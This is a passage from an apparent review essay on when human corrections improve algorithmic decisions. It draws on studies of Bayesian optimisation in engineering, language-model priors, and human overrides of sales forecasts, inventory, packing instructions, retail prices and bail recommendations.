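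Engineers would be strongly tempted to intervene. The algorithms produced recipes without explanations and tested only one per batch, which looks inefficient in a laboratory. They also tried exploratory recipes that seemed like a step backwards. Engineers could easily mistake these for errors, which would encourage algorithm aversion.

There is also evidence that an engineer can improve on the algorithm's final solution. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) reports tests in which a laser cut real wafers into chips. Bayesian optimisation tuned 11 settings with only a technician watching and reached 3.25 wafers an hour, compared with 3.01 for an expert's manual process. A process engineer then started from the optimiser's solution and reached 4.03.

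The engineer's further trials may explain part of that gain, since the optimiser might also have improved with more trials. But the two tasks differ in a way that could reverse the best order. The etch game ended when a recipe met six tight tolerances. In the dicing task, the optimiser had already found a process that met the requirements, so the engineer could concentrate on speed.

### Getting the early knowledge from a language model

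The algorithms in the etch game began with no knowledge of the field. Kanarik and colleagues recognised that an algorithm with good prior knowledge might compete with their human-first strategy. Language models have since become an obvious source of such knowledge.

*Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (2025) repeated an earlier test in which a language model was given a description of the problem and suggested the first trials. The study measured *regret*, the gap between the best result so far and the best possible one. Starting points from Llama 3.1 70B led to lower regret than random or evenly spread ones, especially early on, and the fullest description worked best. The task was tuning machine-learning software, a subject that is common in language models' training data.

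*Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026) applied the idea to making materials. A language model used the scientific literature to propose the range of conditions to search and the first experiments, the two things the expert provided in the etch game. For the same number of samples, the search found a better set of trade-offs than one that began with evenly spread conditions. Both studies used an uninformed start as the baseline, which is much easier to beat than a senior engineer.

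Language models have been less convincing at running the whole search. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) had language-model agents plan a series of experiments in genetics and chemistry. The agents did equally well when the researchers secretly shuffled the results, so they apparently chose experiments from prior knowledge and learned nothing from the outcomes. Classical methods consistently beat them, though newer models may make better use of feedback. The researchers propose that the language model supply prior knowledge and a conventional method handle the data, a division of labour similar to the one in the etch game.

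*Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) criticises existing systems for using the language model's advice only once, at the start, or letting the optimiser override it later. If the V-shaped curve applies to these systems, this may be less of a weakness than it sounds, since general knowledge was most useful early in the etch game and precise data mattered more near the target. *LABO* (2026) keeps the language model involved longer by using its predictions alongside a limited number of real experiments.

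If a language model can do the rough tuning, the best time for the engineer to hand control to the algorithm is earlier, perhaps before the first trial. The engineer would still know things that no published source contains, such as a fault in a particular machine.

Engineers also add options that were outside the algorithm's original search. *VPEvolve* (2026) deals with lithography, the step that prints a chip's pattern through a mask. A correction program adjusts the mask so that the pattern prints accurately, and engineers write the recipe for that program. Bayesian optimisation can tune the settings that engineers choose in advance. But when a simulation or test chip reveals a badly printed spot, engineers often write a new rule for similar shapes, with conditions and values that were not in the original search. An optimiser that took over before the spot appeared could not have found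 that rule. The engineer still has to test the rule, because it can fix one spot and leave another as the worst. *VPEvolve* uses a language model to write such rules too.

### Ways to take in corrections during the search

The engineer and the algorithm can share control. The tutorial by Yu and colleagues describes a loop in which the optimiser proposes several candidates, and the expert either picks one or rejects them all and suggests another. The expert can do this on every trial, or only when the model's predictions are very uncertain or several candidates score about equally.

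Rejecting a design gives the optimiser no new data, because the design isn't tested. The model still predicts that the design will perform well, so the optimiser will probably propose it again. Students ran into this problem with the system described in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (Savage and del Rio Chanona, 2024). One student used a whole trial on a design they expected to be bad "to stop it getting recommended". Others asked for a way to mark options they disliked. Savage and del Rio Chanona left this out because a mistaken dislike could steer the search away from the best design.

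At each step, their system offers the expert a short menu of designs. One is the design that ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have tested. The others are also promising according to the model but differ clearly from that design and from each other. The expert can always fall back on the optimiser's first choice, and can override it only with another of these promising designs.

Savage and del Rio Chanona first tested the system with simulated experts of varying skill. On two-dimensional problems with exact measurements, an expert had to identify the best of four options about 75 percent of the time to beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation. When the measurements had random errors of 5 percent, picking at random matched ordinary Bayesian optimisation, and with errors of 10 percent, it beat it.

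With exact measurements, a moderately skilled expert slowed the search down, which gives some support to the warning about intervening. The results with noisy measurements make it harder to claim that human expertise speeds the search up. If random choices also help, the benefit may come from testing a wider variety of designs. A fair test of human judgement should therefore compare it with random selection from the same options.

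Six postgraduate students in chemical engineering then used the system in simulation to design a coiled reactor and to control a process in which microbes make a pigment. On average they did better than ordinary Bayesian optimisation on both tasks, though their lead on the reactor shrank as the trials went on. On the pigment task, much of the improvement came at the start, when the students could choose up to eight initial designs. They mostly used simple rules, such as keeping the light constant or increasing it steadily. The researchers did not compare the students' choices with random ones, so the value of the later choices is unclear. The importance of the early choices fits the pattern in the etch game.

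### Preferences that fade

Another method records the expert's opinions before the search and gives them less weight with each trial. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* applies it to laser fusion, in which lasers compress and heat a pellet of fuel, to find the combination of five laser settings that releases the most energy. A facility can fire at most about ten shots in a day of experiments and has only a few such days a year.

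Two physicists spent about an hour choosing which setting seemed more promising in each of 100 pairs. The program turned their choices into a preference model, which gives any setting *x* a score *μ*E(*x*) with variance *σ*E². A second model, trained on related simulations and updated after every shot, predicts the energy *μ*M(*x*) with variance *σ*M². At shot *t*, the program combines the two models in three steps.

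1. It increases the variance of the experts' score to *v* = *σ*E² + *γt*²*σ*M². The constant *γ* controls how fast their influence fades, and the researchers set it to 0.1.
2. It gives the experts' score the weight *w* = *σ*M² / (*v* + *σ*M²), so a larger *v* means less influence.
3. It calculates the combined prediction *wμ*E(*x*) + (1 − *w*)*μ*M(*x*).

The program then proposes two shots, one based on the combined prediction and one on the second model alone. An expert sees both, with explanations, and chooses which to fire.

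If *r* is the ratio *σ*E²/*σ*M², the weight simplifies to

*w* = 1 / (1 + *r* + *γt*²).

The table shows the weight for two constant values of *r*. In the first case, the two models are equally uncertain, and in the second, the preference model has a tenth of the other model's variance because the physicists' answers were very consistent.

| Shot | Weight on the experts, *r* = 1 | Weight on the experts, *r* = 0.1 |
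|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 4 | 28% | 37% |
| 7 | 14% | 17% |
| 10 | 8% | 9% |
| 30 | 1% | 1% |

In a real search, the second model would usually become more certain with each shot. This would raise *r* and make the experts' weight fall faster.

The "no-harm" guarantee follows from the *t*² in the formula. As the number of shots grows without limit, *w* approaches zero whatever the experts said. The combined prediction then converges to the second model's, and the two proposed shots converge to each other, so the expert's choice between them stops mattering. In the long run, the search behaves as if nobody had stated any preferences.

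But a fusion team has ten shots a day. If the physicists are consistent but wrong, their opinion has 83 percent of the weight on the first shot and still more than a third on the fourth. That weight doesn't get close to zero until the day is over.

Guarantees of this kind usually concern the average loss per trial, which approaches zero as the search goes on. If bad advice wastes the first five of *T* trials, the wasted share is 5/*T*, which also approaches zero, so the guarantee still holds. That share is only half a percent of a 1,000-trial search, but half of a ten-trial search. At the etch game's price of $2,000 per recipe, five wasted trials would cost $10,000, nearly a fifth of the $52,000 median. A laboratory with few trials needs a limit on the loss after ten of them, which the long-run guarantee does not provide.

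The tests are more encouraging than the guarantee. With the physicists' help, the method found the best laser settings in four shots, compared with nine for rival methods. The shots were simulated, and the researchers repeated the search only five times.

In a test of poor advice, the preference pairs came from the worst region of the search space. The method performed worse, but on most tasks it still matched a leading method that uses no expert. Another test varied how often the experts' answers were right. The lowest rate was 50 percent, which is equivalent to guessing at random. An expert who is consistently wrong, perhaps because of experience with a different machine, could do more damage than one who guesses.

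### Keeping the human in the lead

In *BO-Muse* (Gupta, Shilton and colleagues, 2023), the usual roles are reversed: the human expert leads the search throughout, and the AI suggests unfamiliar designs. Each tested batch contains one design from the expert and one from the AI. Because experts tend to stay close to what they know, the researchers make the AI explore more than an ordinary optimiser would.

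With this arrangement, neither side can veto the other. Gupta, Shilton and colleagues prove that the search still converges if the human's suggestions are useless, but every second experiment is then effectively wasted. The added expense depends on how a laboratory pays for its trials. At the etch game's prices, adding a human recipe to each batch would raise the cost of a batch from $2,000 to $3,000. If each test needs its own run of the machine, the cost doubles.

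The researchers tried the method on a spacecraft debris shield that had to stop a steel cube travelling at 7 kilometres a second and weigh as little as possible. An expert with 20 years of experience in such simulations worked with the AI through 13 batches, choosing from more than 577,000 combinations of materials, thicknesses and gaps.

By the third batch, the expert had a conventional design that stopped the cube and weighed 14.3 kg/m². The next five batches brought no improvement, and the expert seemed to ignore the AI. Then the AI suggested putting a Kevlar composite layer directly against a steel plate. The cube went through, but the expert made the layers thicker, and the new version stopped it at 16.9 kg/m². In the final batch, the expert thinned the steel, and the shield still stopped the cube at 13.8 kg/m², making it the lightest successful design. The expert said they would not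 otherwise have considered this arrangement, and it is still unclear why it works.

All 13 of the AI's own designs failed. An engineer who judged the AI by whether its proposals worked would have switched it off, yet one of the failed designs led to the best shield. The gain was small, about 3 percent of the weight, and the expert did not also work through the problem without the AI. The researchers also ran a trial in which eight postdocs and students tuned machine-learning classifiers. The four who worked with the AI did better than the four who worked alone, but the groups were very small.

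The shield expert was useful late in the search, whereas the expert in the etch game had become a burden by that stage. This may be because the two searches stalled for different reasons. The etch engineer was in the right region and needed an exact combination of settings, which an optimiser is well suited to find. The shield expert was refining the wrong type of design, and needed a new idea and the skill to make it work.

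### When the optimiser leads

People may also object to an optimiser that gets better results. In *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques*, Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022) asked 40 novice designers to tune four settings of a technique for touching distant objects in virtual reality, aiming for speed and accuracy. Half the designers adjusted the settings themselves. The others tested 40 designs that a Bayesian optimiser proposed, then chose three from the best of them.

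The optimiser's group produced more accurate designs, with an average error of 1.5 centimetres compared with 2.2, and no significant difference in speed. But these designers also spent 78 minutes on the task, compared with 52, and ran 40 full evaluations, compared with about 12, so some of the gain may come from more testing.

Designers in the optimiser's group reported less mental effort and were about as satisfied with the result, but they felt much less in control, less able to express their ideas and less like owners of the design. One said it felt like "working for the AI". Another wanted to reduce one particular setting but had no way to tell the optimiser. A third called it a waste of time to evaluate designs they knew would not work. When the optimiser tried something exploratory and the result got worse, some designers thought it was broken and others blamed themselves.

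Kanarik and colleagues predicted that process engineers would react this way. Again, the designers couldn't intervene, so the experiment shows that people want to correct an optimiser but not whether their corrections would help.

Chan and colleagues suggest telling designers whether a trial is meant to explore or to improve on the best design so far, which would at least stop them from mistaking exploration for a fault. They also propose letting designers point the search in a direction without choosing the exact settings, or running the optimiser in the background and having it make a suggestion when the designer gets stuck. The last option would restore designers' sense of control, but they would have to recognise when they were stuck. Several designers in the group without an optimiser knew they had left many alternatives untried, and one was unhappy with the result but did not want to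 take the time to start again.

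## Human adjustments to forecasts, orders, packing and prices

In the design experiments, each person made at most a few dozen choices, and the researchers often had to decide themselves which answer was right. Retailers and manufacturers have far more data. Their software proposes thousands of forecasts, orders and prices a week, employees change some of them, and the company soon knows what it sold.

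### Sales forecasts

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* from a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. At each company, a program extrapolated each product's past sales, and staff from departments such as marketing and production could then change the result. Both the program's forecast and the final one were recorded. Because changing a forecast does little to change what customers buy, the researchers could compare both with actual sales and see how accurate the forecast would have been without the staff's changes, which is rarely possible.

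The three manufacturers changed between 61 and 92 percent of their monthly forecasts, according to an earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006). The table shows the results for the forecasts they changed. "Error" is the gap between forecast and sales, as a percentage of sales.

| | Raised forecasts (4,013) | Lowered forecasts (3,392) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error before the change | 29.1% | 46.9% |
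| Average error after the change | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Median error before the change | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| Median error after the change | 17.6% | 15.7% |
| Right direction, smaller half of changes | 55% | 63% |
| Right direction, larger half of changes | 74% | 79% |

Lowering a forecast usually helped. Raising one reduced the median error slightly, but some increases were so excessive that the average error rose. Measuring error as a percentage exaggerates that rise, because a forecast of three times actual sales is 200 percent off, while a forecast of a third of actual sales is only 67 percent off. Even so, about a third of the increases were in the wrong direction, because the original forecast was already too high.

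Of the smaller increases, 55 percent were in the right direction, which is little better than chance. A change in the right direction can still make a forecast less accurate if it is too large. If the program forecasts 600 units and the company sells 700, raising the forecast improves it only if the new figure is below 800.

Overall, the manufacturers' changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, calculate that banning increases would have reduced it by more than 20 points, but that seems to be the gain on the lowered forecasts alone (46.9 minus 26.6). Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts that staff changed, the gain is about 9 points, still more than twice what the companies achieved.

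Fildes and Goodwin explain the effect of size by forecasters' reasons for making large and small changes. Forecasters tend to make a large change only when they have good information, such as news of a promotion, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. Their small changes are often attempts to hedge or to show that they are doing their job. People also find reasons for random movements in a sales graph.

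They attribute the effect of direction to optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. They found no evidence that forecasters had simply expected the effects of promotions too early. When forecasters adjusted a forecast in the wrong direction, whether up or down, and then raised the next period's forecast, that increase was also mistaken 43 percent of the time.

The retailer's results looked much worse, with its forecasters' upward adjustments raising the average error from 32 to 65 percent. But the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, which should be higher than likely sales. Some of the apparent harm therefore came from a difference in aims, as it did with the students who wanted a strong bracket more than a light one. However, the forecasters had never defined what they meant by "forecast", so colleagues could easily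 have mistaken a stock target for a prediction.

The companies also left some of the program's worst forecasts uncorrected. At the manufacturers, the forecasts that nobody changed had an average error of 60.5 percent, whereas repeating the previous month's sales would have given an average error of 37.5 percent. The program had the lower median error (13.6 percent, against 22.2 percent for repeating the previous month's sales), so its forecasts were usually adequate but occasionally far off.

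*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) found the same pattern in about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Human changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Increases were more likely to reduce accuracy, while decreases usually improved it, particularly large ones. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias improved them further.

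However, there was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the program lacked. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a talk on the same data, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) said that a large error in the previous forecast is one thing that prompts forecasters to change the next. But a single large error may be due to chance, in which case it is no reason to change the next forecast.

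This makes it harder to attribute the successful decreases to private information. A forecaster may have known that a customer was about to leave, or the program's forecast may have been visibly too high, perhaps because it was still reacting to last month's promotion. Anyone looking at the graph could have made the second kind of correction, and better software would make it unnecessary.

### What to keep in stock

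More accurate forecasts don't necessarily raise profits, so some retailers have run experiments that measure profit directly. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports one at a chain that sells replacement car parts. A data-driven tool proposed which parts to remove from which stores, and the chain's merchants could override it and keep them there. For each of 4,397 parts, the chain followed the tool in a random 15 percent of the stores and the merchant's decision in the rest.

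The merchants' overrides reduced overall profitability by 5.77 percent. They raised it for parts in the growth stage, when sales are still rising, and lowered it for mature and declining parts. The gain per growing part was roughly three times the loss per mature or declining part, but growing parts were a minority.

The split makes sense if merchants know things the sales history doesn't yet contain. A part for a recent car model has little sales history to forecast from, and a merchant may have heard from suppliers or garages that demand is coming. For an old part, the history already contains most of the relevant information, and a merchant who keeps it in stock may just be reluctant to drop it.

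A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to set stock levels. Profit was 4.92 percent higher than with full automation.

The web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and works out when such changes make a forecast more accurate. Let *ε* be the algorithm's error and *η* the merchant's change, so that the new error is *ε* + *η*. The variance of the error then changes by

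*σ*η² + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*).

The first term is the noise that the merchant adds and is always positive. The second is negative if the merchant tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The change reduces the variance only if

cov(*ε*, *η*) < −½*σ*η².

A merchant with private information can therefore still make the forecast worse if the changes also contain enough guesswork. In this experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 units of variance and removed 4,130, a net improvement of 1,768. The changes were also close to the ideal size. By the same formula, shrinking every change by an eighth to reach it would have increased the improvement by only about 2 percent.

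The gains were uneven. The merchants reduced the mean squared error of the forecasts by about 60 percent on the 521 growth products, but made almost no difference on average on established products. When Kesavan and colleagues sorted the products by the previous year's profit, the top fifth accounted for 97 percent of the net gain. The merchants reduced profits in three of the lower tenths. The chain could have limited the merchants' changes to the top fifth, which it could identify in advance, and kept almost all of the gain.

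Comparing the two experiments provides only suggestive evidence that people should correct a program's inputs and leave its decisions alone. Correcting inputs could work better because a merchant who expects higher demand may be right about the demand but wrong about how much stock it justifies, and changing the input leaves that calculation to the algorithm. But the experiments also differed in the decision at stake and the mix of products, and neither randomly assigned merchants to change inputs or decisions.

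*Investigating the added value of integrating human judgement* compares restricting planners' adjustments to forecasts with feeding their judgement into the forecasting model. It then uses an optimisation model to turn the forecasts into stock levels and profits. Feeding the judgement in was more profitable, but where restrictions improved accuracy, it captured less of that benefit.

Store managers who place orders may also have information that the ordering system lacks. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) cites a 2010 study which concluded that giving managers discretion may raise profits for this reason.

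Language models may take over some of this advantage. In the experiment reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants placed orders with recommendations from a language model and could override them. Some shipments never arrived, but a conventional ordering algorithm kept counting them as stock in transit and so ordered too little. A person could notice this and write the shipment off, but so could a language model interpreting the same records. People also reacted to shifts in demand, as the model could. They still improved on its recommendations, which suggests that each sometimes caught what the other missed.

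### Packing boxes

In the warehouses of the online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm specifies which box workers should use for an order and how they should arrange the items in it. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, typically by using a larger box.

Workers may deviate from an algorithm's packing instructions for two reasons. In an *information deviation*, the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't and has a better solution. For example, a padded jacket might not fit in the box because its recorded dimensions are wrong. In a *complexity deviation*, the worker can't or won't carry out the instructions exactly. For example, the items would fit if the worker turned each one the right way and packed them in the right order, but using a bigger box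 is easier.

Even using a larger box because the recommended one is hard to pack may be sensible for the worker. The algorithm selects boxes that will be as full as possible, without accounting for how hard they are to pack. Requiring workers to follow its instructions would save cardboard but take more labour. However, a worker who tries the small box first and then gives up wastes time as well as cardboard.

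Sun and colleagues therefore developed a new algorithm that predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and adjusts the instructions for those packages in advance. According to the Kellogg School of Management, orders went at random to the old or new algorithm in a two-week experiment in 2018 with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and packing time fell by 4.5 percent. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) puts the potential saving at more than $2.6 million a year.

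Many of the workers' corrections were slow and wasteful individually, but the record of them revealed a drawback that the algorithm had not accounted for. The drop in packing time is stronger evidence of improvement than the drop in deviations, because a company can always reduce deviations by proposing whatever people would have done anyway, even if the work gets no better or cheaper.

### Changing prices

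Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, has run two of the few randomised experiments on human corrections inside a working business. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) report them in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*. Each week, software forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 discount levels. An algorithm then sets discounts of up to 70 percent to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target and staying within safety limits, such as a maximum week-to-week change.

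Category managers, who specialise in a type of clothing, can override these prices only by lowering them. They might do so after noticing a change in fashion or a build-up of unsold stock. Other managers approve the discounts in batches that can contain thousands of products, and check only whether the overall level of discount suits the country. Overrides covered about 7 percent of daily prices and 15 percent of revenue.

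The algorithm sets a separate price for each country, but a category manager's discount applies in all of them. So a manager who correctly sees that boots are too expensive in one country will also cut their price in every other country.

For a pilot, the company wanted to block only overrides that it expected to do badly. It rated each override by comparing the profit margins its own tools predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's. An override with a predicted margin of 12 percent, compared with 30 percent at the algorithm's price, would get a low rating. The company took the worst-rated half of all overrides, involving about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random selection of them for 15 days without the category managers' knowledge.

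The main experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. It blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its rating.

| What Zalando blocked | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: worst-rated half of overrides | −60% | +237% |
| Main experiment: all overrides, effect on the whole range | −4% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |
| Main experiment: all overrides, effect on the overridden products | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
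| – the worse-rated half of these | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| – the better-rated half of these | −51% | −32% |

The pilot's 237 percent is less dramatic than it looks because it was measured against a small total. With the overrides in place, losses on some products offset profits on others. The main experiment also did not reproduce this result. Blocking the worse-rated half of its overrides, which corresponds to the pilot's whole sample, raised profit by only 11 percent, with a margin of error of about 19 points either way. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the smaller sample, but even the top of that range is far below the pilot's figure. The managers' discounts were much shallower in the main experiment, which may explain part of the difference.

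Blocking all the managers' overrides may well have reduced profit, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the overridden products runs from a 29 percent loss to a 4 percent gain. The clearest finding is that blocking overrides in the better-rated half cut profit by almost a third.

Two weeks is also a short time in fashion retail. Blocking a discount raises the margin on each sale but leaves more stock, which the company may later have to sell for less. If the managers were discounting to clear a surplus, their decisions might have looked better in a longer experiment.

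### Can the pricing software judge its own critics?

The rating came from the firm's own pricing tools, so it is least reliable for corrections that depend heavily on information those tools lack. Suppose a manager knows that a style is about to go out of fashion, but the demand forecast doesn't account for this. The forecast will overestimate sales at the old price, so the software will give the manager's discount a low rating.

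The experiments measured actual profit, so they were not circular. Overrides with better ratings did better on average. But the worse-rated half may still include good overrides, and a company that automatically blocks that half will never find out about them.

It is also not certain why the better-rated overrides succeeded. Huelden and colleagues believe the safety limits explain much of their success. If the algorithm isn't allowed to cut a price by more than a certain amount in a week, a deeper cut may be better according to its own forecast. A manager who makes that cut gets a good rating and a higher profit. The manager may have contributed knowledge of the market, or may just have been allowed to exceed the limit. In the second case, loosening the limit would achieve the same thing without the manager. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

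Other pricing studies suggest that private information matters less. Huelden and colleagues cite Garcia and colleagues' work on hotels, where managers had private information, or thought they did, but did not necessarily set better prices than the algorithm recommended. They also cite Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, who trained a model on a salesperson's past prices and found in a field experiment that its recommendations increased profit. The model used no information that the salesperson lacked, so the gain probably came from applying the same judgement more consistently.

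Habit can drive corrections too. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines seven clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara. A pricing tool had raised revenue by almost 6 percent in a pilot, but after the full launch in 2010 country managers often ignored it and kept following an older rule of thumb that focused on how long the stock would last. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional week needed to sell the stock was associated with a 2.3 percent higher probability of departing from the tool's price. Having more prices to set was also associated with more departures in those countries, but it was weakly associated with fewer at franchises, where managers seem to have left the extra work to the tool.

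Zara then displayed the revenue measure that the tool was maximising, but this had no significant effect. After it added a reference point showing whether a figure was good, franchise managers followed the tool 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4 percent. They had the final say throughout, so they apparently needed a way to see what the tool was designed to achieve. The comparison shows what made managers depart from the tool, but not that each departure was a mistake.

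### What the useful corrections contained

Across these companies, corrections did best when the person could plausibly have known something specific that the system lacked, such as a coming promotion or the prospects of a new part. The least successful corrections reflected a general belief or habit: optimism about sales, attachment to an old rule, or one discount for every country.

We mostly have to infer what information people had when they made adjustments, because hardly anyone recorded it. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69 percent of companies said they recorded the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four that the researchers observed did so effectively. For example, we know that merchants did well with growth products, but we don't know what information they had about those products.

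Chen (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, lists three situations in which human knowledge can improve an algorithm's decision even when data are plentiful. The algorithm may lack information about the field, such as what competitors are doing, its model may have the wrong form, or its data may be contaminated. The need for human help may last longer in the first situation than in the other two. Once someone has pointed out a bad model or contaminated data, the company can fix the fault and no longer needs the correction, but people will still have to supply new information about competitors.

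The same record of successful corrections can justify different responses. A company should fix the program if planners keep lowering its forecasts after promotions, but if merchants keep hearing about new demand before it reaches the sales data, the company should give them a good way to enter what they hear.

### What carries over to design

Correcting inputs is probably the most useful idea to borrow. An engineer who learns of a vibration load can thicken an arm of the bracket by guesswork, or enter the load and run the program again. The second method uses both the engineer's knowledge of the load and the program's ability to work out where metal should go. But some objections, such as a mechanic's difficulty in reaching a bolt, may be hard to express as an input.

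The packing experiment also closely resembles a case in which machinists keep enlarging the inside corners of brackets designed by a program because the cutting tool won't fit. The firm can add the tool's radius to the program's constraints, and the program will then account for it when it places the rest of the metal. Zalando's uniform discounts resemble a standing rule to add two millimetres to every part, which may be right for the bracket that prompted it but wasteful for the others.

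The finding about the direction of adjustments doesn't apply to design work. Forecasters raised their figures too readily because they and their colleagues hoped for sales. Engineers may add too much metal because they fear a failure, or remove too much because they are under pressure to save weight, and none of these studies shows which is more common.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance in design. A 1 percent change to a forecast can change its error by only about 1 percent of the forecast, so small tweaks mostly waste time. But in design, moving a bolt hole by a millimetre or sharpening a corner can greatly increase the stress there, so a firm that reviewed only large changes would miss some of the most dangerous ones.

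The percentages don't transfer to design work either. A retailer can randomly block thousands of price changes and measure the financial results two weeks later, because a wrong price for a pair of boots does little harm. Nobody would randomly block an engineer's objection to a bracket that holds up a jet engine, although a firm could still simulate both versions of the bracket.

Engineers can also repeat the retailer's mistake of mixing a prediction with a safety margin. Suppose the best estimate of the load on a bracket is 10 kilonewtons. An engineer enters 12 to be safe, and the program, which is designed to take a best estimate, multiplies it by a safety factor of 1.5. The bracket is then designed for 18 kilonewtons instead of the 15 required by the firm's standard, and is heavier than anyone intended. Fildes and Goodwin advise forecasters to estimate the most likely demand first and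 allow for the costs of being wrong in a separate step. An engineer who did the same would enter 10 and, if 1.5 seemed too low, argue for a higher factor.

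## Which people and which tasks yield useful corrections

Most of the results from retail are averages over many employees, and an average can lead a company to the wrong policy. Suppose ten engineers each review 100 proposals. Nine of them each spoil three more proposals than they fix, and the tenth fixes 12 more than they spoil. The company ends up with 15 fewer good designs than if nobody had made corrections, so a manager who sees only the total would stop all corrections. The company would do better to keep only the tenth engineer's corrections, if it could identify that engineer.

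### Judges who beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) looked for such people among 62 bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

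The researchers estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 percent did better. On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release.

A strict judge releases fewer people and may see less misconduct without being better at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, the researchers asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. But the judge had detained some of those 80, so nobody knows whether they would have committed misconduct if released.

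The researchers got around this by using the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random, so each judge's defendants were similar on average. For any group of defendants, such as those with low scores, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. Some judges released nearly everyone in the group. The researchers extended a line through the points to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released. Repeating this for different cut-off scores gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

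The estimated rate is 14.7 percent for all defendants and 15.9 percent for the 83 percent who were released. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the detained defendants would have had a rate of only about 9 percent if released, which would mean the judges were detaining the wrong people. The 14.7 percent estimate has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the judges may have done better than this, but these figures give no evidence that the judges as a group could pick out the riskier defendants.

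The result doesn't depend much on where the line goes. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed either the best or the worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

The size of the skilled minority is less certain. The 10 percent estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20 percent. The estimate falls to 5 percent when judges are compared with a more sophisticated machine-learning algorithm. But luck alone does not explain the differences between judges, since those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise.

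Even so, an average of about 600 cases per judge was too few for the researchers to rate most individual judges reliably. An engineering firm that designs a few dozen brackets a year has little chance of identifying its best reviewers from results alone.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues classed judges as low-skill if they had at least a 90 percent chance of being worse than the algorithm, and everyone else as high-skill. Even a judge with an 80 percent chance of being worse would therefore count as high-skill. On average, though, misconduct under the high-skill judges was 1.5 points below the algorithm's rate, while under the low-skill judges it was 3.5 points above.

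The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group, but the researchers tested several traits, so this may be a coincidence.

The difference seems to come from private information. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm also had. High-skill judges did better than the model of their own behaviour, while low-skill judges did worse than theirs. Whatever the judges added to the shared facts therefore improved the high-skill group's decisions and worsened the low-skill group's.

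Much of this extra information was in a report that every judge received. Low-skill judges were less willing to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicts risk well. They were more willing to release people for whom a court officer had noted aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the low-skill group gave more weight to race, and the high-skill group gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

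Low-skill judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, while the rate for high-skill judges hardly changed.

Better prediction may explain only part of the high-skill judges' results. They were also more likely to order supervision or drug treatment, which could have prevented some misconduct. Similarly, an engineer who approves a lightweight bracket but requires monthly inspections may get a better result without being better at judging brackets.

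### Deciding, creating and who is stronger alone

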